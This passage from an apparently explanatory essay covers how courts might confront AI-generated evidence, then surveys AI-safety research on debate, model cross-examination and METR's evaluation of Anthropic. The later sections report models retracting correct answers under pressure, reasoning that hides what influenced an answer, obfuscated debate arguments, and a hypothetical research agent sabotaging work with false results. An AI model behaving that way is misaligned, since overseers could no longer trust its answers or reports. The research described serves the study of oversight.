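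Cost is another problem. Welton notes that one defendant needed $15,000 for a review of TrueAllele's code, and he advises public defenders not to request code by default. Written questions and maintenance logs cost much less, though the defense may still need an expert to understand the answers. If the prosecution has to bring a programmer to court, it bears more of the cost. Welton also suggests that legislatures fund open-source software, which would end disputes over access to the code, though reviewing it would still cost money.

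Like Roth, *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence (2024)* starts earlier, with how systems are developed. The first of its five proposed rights for the accused is that developers build and test systems in ways that minimize error and bias. The paper also proposes abolishing trade secret privileges. Testing before use is cheaper for defendants because one good study can serve thousands of them, but such a study cannot show what happened to a particular swab.

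### Coleman's case for a human witness

Coleman argues that the prosecution must produce a live person to answer for a machine's testimonial statement, or the judge must exclude it. He thinks code, records and testing are not enough by themselves. He says a person on the stand helps the jury judge reliability, since people can explain a system in ordinary language, take an oath and sometimes recant. But he would require a witness even for a machine that had never made a mistake.

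Coleman bases his proposal on dignity, drawing on the view, associated with Kant, that every person has inherent worth and that others must not treat a person merely as a means to an end. He argues that when someone's freedom is at stake, respect for that worth requires the accuser to face the defendant and acknowledge them as a fellow human being. It also requires letting defendants take part in their own defense. A machine can supply information that helps a defendant contest a charge, but it cannot acknowledge anyone. He compares a trial without human accusers to repeatedly asking a company's automated phone line for a "representative," but with a person's liberty at stake.

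Coleman finds support in Raleigh's treason trial, where Raleigh asked more than once to meet his accuser "face to face." He also points out that the Clause contains the word "confronted," not "contested."

Coleman concedes that dignity is ill-defined, and he reproduces two competing lists of what American judges have meant by it. Some defendants might find it more degrading to face a human accuser than to examine code, so he suggests that courts could offer both and let the defendant choose.

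More seriously, dignity does not explain why the right should cover only testimonial statements. A man convicted partly on a recorded 911 call may never face the caller, and the insult to him seems just as great. Coleman takes the *Crawford* rule as given, so he uses dignity to explain what confrontation requires but not when the right applies.

His argument is most convincing on responsibility. A lawyer can press a witness to repeat the accusation in front of the defendant or disown it. The witness must then decide whether to vouch for the machine, which is close to what Clark wants from a conscience catcher.

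Coleman calls the person who must appear the "proximate witness" and offers four criteria for choosing one:

- Involvement, meaning how much the person had to do with the system or with the evidence in this case.
- Knowledge of how the system works, how often it fails and what procedures the laboratory follows.
- Representativeness, meaning how much of the whole process the person can speak for.
- Responsibility for the system, for the people who run it or for the evidence.

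Judges could give some criteria more weight than others, or set a default witness for each type of evidence. For automated DNA tests, the default might be the head of the laboratory or a supervisor who handles quality control.

In his own example, Coleman suggests that courts could require an analyst to check the language model's report before it leaves the laboratory. It would not be enough to sign the report without checking it properly, and the analyst would need sufficient time and information, as well as the authority to overrule the machine. After the check, the analyst would either reject the report or adopt it as the laboratory's work and take responsibility for it. The prosecution would then have to call that analyst to testify.

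### What the proximate witness might not know

An analyst who does all this could still know very little about what happened. A careful analyst should notice that the language model misstated the likelihood ratio, and might question the number of contributors. But the analyst never saw the robot label the swab, just as Charlotte Cothern, the reviewer in *Busby*, had not seen the substance she identified.

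Coleman has a good answer to part of this objection. *Smith* involved a substitute for Elizabeth Rast, who had done the tests and would have been a better witness. In a fully automated laboratory, no person did the tests, so the reviewer replaces no one. Coleman also relies on *United States v. Owens* (1988), in which the Supreme Court said that the Clause guarantees an opportunity for effective cross-examination, not that the cross-examination will succeed. He compares the proximate witness to a witness with partial memory loss, whose testimony can satisfy the Clause despite the gaps.

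The comparison is weaker than it looks. A forgetful eyewitness at least saw the event, and a lawyer can ask about the lighting or the distance. The analyst in Coleman's example never had the missing information. Coleman replies that a defendant gains something by making the witness admit ignorance in front of the jury. That is true, but jurors may conclude only that DNA testing is complicated.

His third criterion works better because it would let a judge require several witnesses if no single person can speak for the whole process. In this case, someone responsible for the robots might testify along with the analyst. Coleman also suggests that the laboratory could automate most of its work and, in the few cases where a defendant demands a witness, repeat the test with a suitable person involved. Retesting could expose a mix-up inside the laboratory if enough of the original sample is left,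 but it would not help if the swab arrived with the wrong barcode.

A human witness may also make weak evidence look better. Coleman cites a 2022 survey study by Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin, which found that human involvement made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate even when those decisions were likely to contain significant errors. He presents this as an advantage, because people are more likely to obey the law if they consider the system legitimate. But a defendant facing a wrong DNA match has reason to worry, because a confident analyst who adopted the report after a brief look could be more persuasive than the report alone.

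Coleman hopes that clear rules would lead companies to design systems with confrontation in mind. If judges excluded reports that nobody could defend, police would have less reason to buy systems that produce them, and manufacturers might add human checks and better information about errors. But the same incentive could produce professional witnesses whose main job is to satisfy the four criteria. Judges would have to find out how often a reviewer had rejected a report.

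### Extending hearsay law to AI

*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article by Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt. Bellin thinks American evidence rules can already handle most AI evidence, but like the drafters of Rule 707, he sees a gap when the witness is not an expert. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

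If a neighbor had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out. Bellin would expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, so that the rule applies to both. He argues that the existing hearsay framework is "surprisingly well-suited" to separating the AI statements that courts should admit from those they should exclude.

Under this rule, the prosecutor in the DNA case could not have a detective read the report to the jury unless an exception applied. The most obvious exception, which often admits records that a business keeps routinely, is a poor fit because in *Melendez-Diaz* the Supreme Court refused to treat laboratory certificates prepared for trial as ordinary business records.

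The prosecutor would therefore probably call a DNA expert, who would have to satisfy Rule 702. Rule 703 might let that expert rely on the automated report even if the court excluded it. The defendant would have someone to question, as Coleman wants, but that expert might be an outsider with no responsibility for the laboratory rather than the analyst who checked the report.

A blog post from Pace University argues that the exceptions to the hearsay rule rest on human nature and behavior, so the output of an autonomous system does not easily meet their requirements. The exception for excited utterances, for example, assumes that a startled person has little time to invent a lie, and nothing comparable is true of a language model. The objection is weaker for business records, which are trustworthy largely because of routine, since a machine can follow a routine. According to the post, a human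 custodian must still vouch for the record, which would give the defense at least one person to question.

The proposal could also exclude useful evidence. According to the Pace post, treating AI statements as hearsay might limit the use of tools that businesses and police depend on. Like Rule 707, the proposal could hurt defendants who have a favorable AI result but cannot afford an expert. The Confrontation Clause proposals, by contrast, could exclude only the prosecution's evidence.

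Others doubt that the gap matters in practice. In testimony the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published for its January 2026 hearing, a witness quoted a law blog's prediction that lawyers would rarely offer AI evidence through a non-expert, who "would be destroyed on cross examination." The witness searched case law for examples and found none. But *Weeden*, in which a detective presented the ShotSpotter summary, comes close to being one.

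Bellin's approach has the practical advantage of not requiring the Supreme Court to decide that a machine can be a witness. But it gives defendants less security because it relies on hearsay rules, which rule-makers can amend or add exceptions to, unlike the Sixth Amendment. Calling an AI statement hearsay also would not automatically create a constitutional right to confront anyone about it, because, as Kagan wrote in *Smith*, evidence rules do not determine the scope of the Confrontation Clause.

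### The same report under each proposal

Coleman works through the DNA report himself. The other outcomes below follow from applying each scholar's general approach to his example.

| Approach | Who testifies | What the defense can examine | Whether the report comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court following *Washington* | Possibly nobody | Whatever ordinary discovery rules provide | Yes, if the prosecution authenticates it |
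| Roth | An expert, operator or programmer, if jurors need one | Error rates, earlier outputs and the system itself | Yes, if the defense had a meaningful chance to impeach it |
| Welton | Anyone who made important judgment calls, and perhaps a programmer | The matching program, its settings and code, and the language model's inputs and outputs | Probably, if the prosecution provides suitable access |
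| Coleman | The analyst who checked and adopted the report, and sometimes others | Not necessarily more than the witness, unless the court adds disclosure | Only if a suitable witness testifies |
| Bellin | Usually an expert | The basis for the expert's opinion | Usually not, though the expert may give an opinion based on it |

Coleman's approach is the strictest about witnesses, but it can leave the defense with little to ask them. A lawyer who has only the report cannot test an analyst's claim that everything looked normal. Records would make the questioning far more effective, because a lawyer who knows that the laboratory also ran the program with three contributors can ask the analyst why the report omits that result.

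Coleman mentions a combination of this kind, which he calls the "Human-Plus Approach," as an optional extra. The court would require both a human witness and access to the machine. That should be the normal rule for a report like this one, with disclosure early enough for an expert to rerun the program before trial. A defendant who does not dispute the DNA could give up the witness. Some states already have notice-and-demand laws, which let the prosecution use a forensic report without a witness unless the defendant objects in time.

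Defendants who plead guilty would still never question the analyst or see the program rerun. Their lawyers may advise them to take a plea deal after reading that the odds are a million to one. Roth's standards for design and operation would help because they apply before anyone decides whether to go to trial. A standard could require the laboratory to attach the matching program's own output to every report, so that the lawyer could catch the language model's mistake before the client pleads.

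## Questioning AI systems directly: debate experiments and outside evaluators

In Coleman's imagined DNA laboratory, a language model wrote the report that misstated the result. Unlike a breath tester, this model could be questioned by a defense lawyer and give a fluent answer in seconds, but deciding how much to believe that answer would be harder.

Courts have barely tried questioning AI systems directly, apart from Schopf's short exchange with Copilot. AI safety researchers have worked on it since at least 2018 because they expect that people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and jurors already face a version of it when they listen to a DNA expert.

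### Two models and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, up to a fixed limit. The judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because the systems are trained to win and only one can, each has a reason to expose the other's false claims and, being equally capable, a good chance of spotting them.

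The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve or check. A judge with limited time can use a written proof to check answers to problems in a class called NP. With a perfectly played debate, the same judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger.

A board game shows how debate can help a judge check a claim that would be impractical to check alone. Suppose a model claims that White can force a win from some position, and Black will get ten moves with 30 options each time. To check the claim alone, the judge would need to see White's answers to about 590 trillion possible sequences of Black's moves. In a debate, the opposing model picks what it considers Black's best moves, the first model replies for White, and the judge only has to look at how that one game ends.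 If White wins, the claim is true, but only if both models played perfectly. A weak opponent might overlook the one move that would have saved Black.

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that could see only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

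The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal, but unlike a witness who answers in words, they could not lie about what a pixel contained.

### Questioning an earlier copy

A debater can exploit the vagueness of ordinary language. Suppose it claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It splits the claim in two, saying that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It then lists 2, 3 and 5 if its opponent challenges the first part, or 5 and 7 if its opponent challenges the second. A judge who sees only one list will not notice that the debater has counted 5 twice.

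Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe OpenAI research on how people can get correct answers from experts in subjects they do not know. They added a cross-examination step to deal with debaters who change their story as the argument develops. A debater may put a question to an earlier version of its opponent and quote the answer to the judge. Because the debaters are programs, researchers can save a copy of each one at every turn. The saved copy has no information about later turns, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them.

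In the example, the opponent asks one copy whether "between 0 and 5" includes 5, and another whether "between 5 and 10" includes it. Neither copy knows what the other was asked. If both answer yes, the double counting is obvious. If either answers no, its half of the claim is false.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of AI debate in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from two moves earlier. The copy has not seen the later moves, so it cannot fit its answers to them. Trial lawyers do something similar when they ask a judge to keep witnesses out of the courtroom until they testify, so that they cannot match their accounts. But nobody can restore a human witness to the state of mind they were in when they made a statement. The paper also suggests giving debaters tools to inspect each other's internal workings for signs of deception.

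For the DNA report, the laboratory would have to save the exact model and all the input it received when it wrote the report. A defense lawyer could then ask a fresh copy what "a million to one" referred to without revealing that the phrase was in dispute, so the model could not tailor its answer to the lawyer's argument. The answer still would not be a memory, because the copy would be composing an explanation for the first time.

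Cross-examination also fails against what debate researchers call obfuscated arguments. A debater makes a long, complicated argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the opponent may be confident that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the mistake. Questioning an earlier copy of the debater doesn't help if the debater never knew where the mistake was, just as no question to Coleman's analyst would have revealed the wrong barcode.

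### What the experiments found

Cohen and colleagues borrowed the term "cross-examination" for a simpler method in *LM vs LM* (2023). One language model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. Another, the examiner, asks it follow-up questions over several turns and looks for inconsistencies. For example, if the examinee claims that a novelist won a prize in 1962, the examiner might ask when the novelist was born, and an answer of 1970 would contradict the claim. The researchers used only written instructions and did not train either model for the task. In tests on factual questions, the method substantially improved detection of false claims.

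Repeated questioning tests whether a model's answers are consistent, which is a real but limited guide to whether they are correct. A model that invents a date may well invent a conflicting one when the examiner returns to the subject, but one that learned a common misconception from thousands of web pages will probably repeat it consistently. Rerunning a prompt, as Schopf did in *Weber*, has the same weakness.

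Khan and colleagues tested debate with more capable models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a long passage and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the passage, but saw the debaters' quotations from it and whether each was genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When other language models acted as judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

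These are large gains, though the verified quotations probably helped a lot. Like the pixels, they gave the judge something neither debater could fake. A chatbot's statement about what is in a DNA file would be much less useful to a jury than one tied to a page the jury could see.

A lawyer who questions a single model gets less help than one who hears two models debate. In this arrangement, which researchers call consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it, with no rival model to object. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in experiments by Khan and others, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

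The experiments probably exaggerate the danger in everyday use, because most chatbots are not wrong half the time and have not been told to defend a false answer. The experiments are closer to litigation. Autenrieth asked ChatGPT to show that 3M was "0% at fault," which put it in much the same position as a consultant with an assigned answer. A homeowner's lawyer who questioned ChatGPT in that same conversation would have been questioning an advocate for 3M, with no opposing advocate to challenge its answers.

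The benefit of debate seems to shrink as the gap between the judge and the debaters grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that measured oversight in four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. The study rated players on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to predict who will win. At the same rating gap, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but success rates declined in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. The paper also cites an earlier finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, but are also better critics. How well debate works therefore depends largely on which of those abilities improves faster.

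*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people as judges and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges. The researchers accounted for what each judge believed before the debate, because a judge who already knows the answer makes debate look better than it is. People corrected their judgments through debate, and those who were less confident benefited more.

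When models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, removing more than a third of its errors, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. Neither result is strong evidence alone. The improvement had a p-value of 0.044, just inside the usual 5% threshold, and the decline had one of 0.068, just outside it. If debate made no difference, about one in 20 independent experiments would still cross that threshold by chance. Both models are well behind the best ones available now. The human results matter more for trials, where people are the judges, and they are encouraging about jurors who are unsure of their opinions.

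A persuasive debater can still win with a bad case. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses a design that could separate the strength of a case from its presentation. Researchers fix the evidence and conclusion of a debate about an accusation, then have language models write the turns in different styles. Because the facts are the same in each version, any change in a judge's verdict must come from the wording. Courts could test AI-written expert reports on mock jurors in the same way.

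### Retractions, reasons and agreement

Language models may abandon a correct answer when challenged, which is a problem for cross-examination because lawyers often press a witness on the theory that a truthful one will hold firm. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues challenged ten models' answers to questions with follow-ups such as the one in the title. On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17%. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may be steadier, but a lawyer would need to know how steady before relying on a retraction.

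Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. When a lawyer challenges every answer, it retracts 6 of the 10 wrong answers (60%) and 36 of the 90 right ones (40%). The model is more likely to retract a wrong answer than a right one, but only one in seven of the retracted answers was wrong. A juror who watched the model retract an answer would probably think the answer was much more likely to be wrong than that.

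Asking a model for its reasons may not reveal how it reached its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out things that influenced them. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular option. When a model switched to the suggested answer after seeing the hint, the hint had presumably caused the switch. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%.

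People also give sincere but mistaken reasons for their decisions, and a human analyst who has seen potentially biasing information cannot redo the work as if they hadn't. A lawyer can repeat the researchers' experiment on a model instead of relying on the model's explanation. If the input to the laboratory's language model had included the suspect's criminal record, the defense could remove the record and generate the report again several times, to allow for random variation. A consistent change in the wording would show that the record had affected the report, whatever reasons the model gave.

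Agreement among several copies of a model rules out little more than random slips. If five unrelated systems each get one question in ten wrong and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together only once in 100,000 questions. Five copies of one model have the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes, so all five might be wrong on nearly one question in ten. Debate has some of the same weakness, since Irving and colleagues proposed training each debater against a copy of itself. A copy trained to win will look for careless errors, but it is unlikely to challenge an error that it shares.

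Some researchers still hope that debate could support a formal argument that a system is safe. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The argument that training through debate has made the agent honest enough to use depends on four claims:

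1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest once the company puts it to work.
4. The work can tolerate some errors.

The second claim looks like the weakest, because a system can do well in a debate by using obfuscated arguments, without being honest. The fourth is a problem for any use in criminal trials, where one false result may lead to a conviction. Buhl treats the argument as a sketch and lists research problems to solve before it would be convincing.

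### Proofs that a computer can check

For a few kinds of claim, nobody needs to question the model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 problems. Chen's (2026) *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* reports that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Such a model can produce papers faster than any team of referees could read them. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion," according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI maths release*.

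The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction from it that was reused in the other two. *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026), from the French site Actu Alt Plus, adds that the company corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours.

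The three withdrawals out of 722, about 0.4%, reflect only the mistakes that someone found in one day. The actual error rate could be higher, because a subtle error could take months to find. OpenAI's notes warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors.

Only some of the results came with a formal proof, which is a proof that a computer can check. A person or a model can write one out in complete detail in a language such as Lean. A small program called a kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something it has already checked. A wrong sign would make a later step fail, so the three withdrawn papers presumably had no complete formal proof of the faulty argument.

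The kernel checks the proof regardless of who wrote it, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model was honest, whether it would change its answer under pressure, or whether its explanation matches what went on inside it. A skeptic can rerun the check on another computer without access to the model or permission from OpenAI, but nobody can check a likelihood ratio from DNA software that way.

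Someone still has to read what the computer has proved. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what the paper's readers think. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0 by convention. A theorem that uses subtraction carelessly could be correct in Lean and still not answer the original question. An author can also add an assumption as an extra axiom, though Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. Reading the statement and the definitions is far less work than reading the whole proof, and a mathematician who did not write the paper can do it.

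Few claims in a criminal trial have this form. Programmers could use a proof checker to show that an accounting program records each cash delivery only once, which would have ruled out the Dalmellington bug in the Post Office's Horizon system. But they couldn't prove that a swab came from a particular doorknob, or that a DNA program's assumptions about missing alleles are realistic, because those claims have to be checked by observation or experiment.

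### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A proof also cannot settle claims about how quickly an AI company is improving its models, and the companies hold nearly all the evidence. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, then spent August 12 to October 29 checking this from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. The evaluators interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa writes that they neither asked to use Anthropic's unreleased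 models nor tried them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, the kind a program can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index Anthropic uses to track its models' benchmark scores over time.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
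|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The lowest of these figures would mean almost no acceleration. METR suggested that the 1.4 could have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The public numbers therefore give more support to the conclusion that progress has sped up than to the figure of two.

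METR also guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no bottleneck holding progress back, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

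Internal access was useful because it let METR compare the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one. Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

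"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed the number was so close to 2. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall. Comparing the public report with another version is similar to confronting a trial witness with an earlier statement. An outsider who could only question Anthropic or Claude would not have known the other version existed.

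METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) included criticism, but agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The evaluators also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help other AI developers move faster.

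Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason is believable for at least some of this, since a rival that learned which training methods had worked could copy them. Perlin made a similar argument about TrueAllele's code, but a New Jersey court still ordered it released to the defense. Readers of METR's assessment have no judge to weigh Anthropic's interest in secrecy against their interest in seeing the details.

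The public is in much the same position as jurors who hear an expert's opinion about a file they cannot see. METR's staff interpreted the data themselves and could question the people who had produced it, so they were better placed than Longoni was with Rast's notes. But Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores, and because METR did not run the models itself, it might have missed a test that the company had set up badly. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached different conclusions, and the public cannot tell how much they would have differed.

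There are reasons to trust METR's judgment. It took no payment from Anthropic, although the company supplied free tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), which METR used mostly for data analysis. It published a conclusion that contradicted the impression Anthropic had given in August. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Its conclusion is more convincing because the evidence changed the team's minds, even if nobody else can see that evidence.

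METR also disclosed some reasons for caution. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that criticizing redactions could jeopardize its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so outsiders cannot know whether the check would have embarrassed the company. An evaluator who has access only by invitation can report that a company withdrew it, but cannot compel the company to restore it.

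A government could compel Anthropic to disclose the full report. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see it and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A less drastic option would be to let a second evaluator examine the redacted evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion. That would resemble the protective order in *Pickett* and keep Anthropic's methods from its competitors. Unlike Cybercheck's maker, Anthropic has the records behind the conclusion, so a second team could start with the records METR read.
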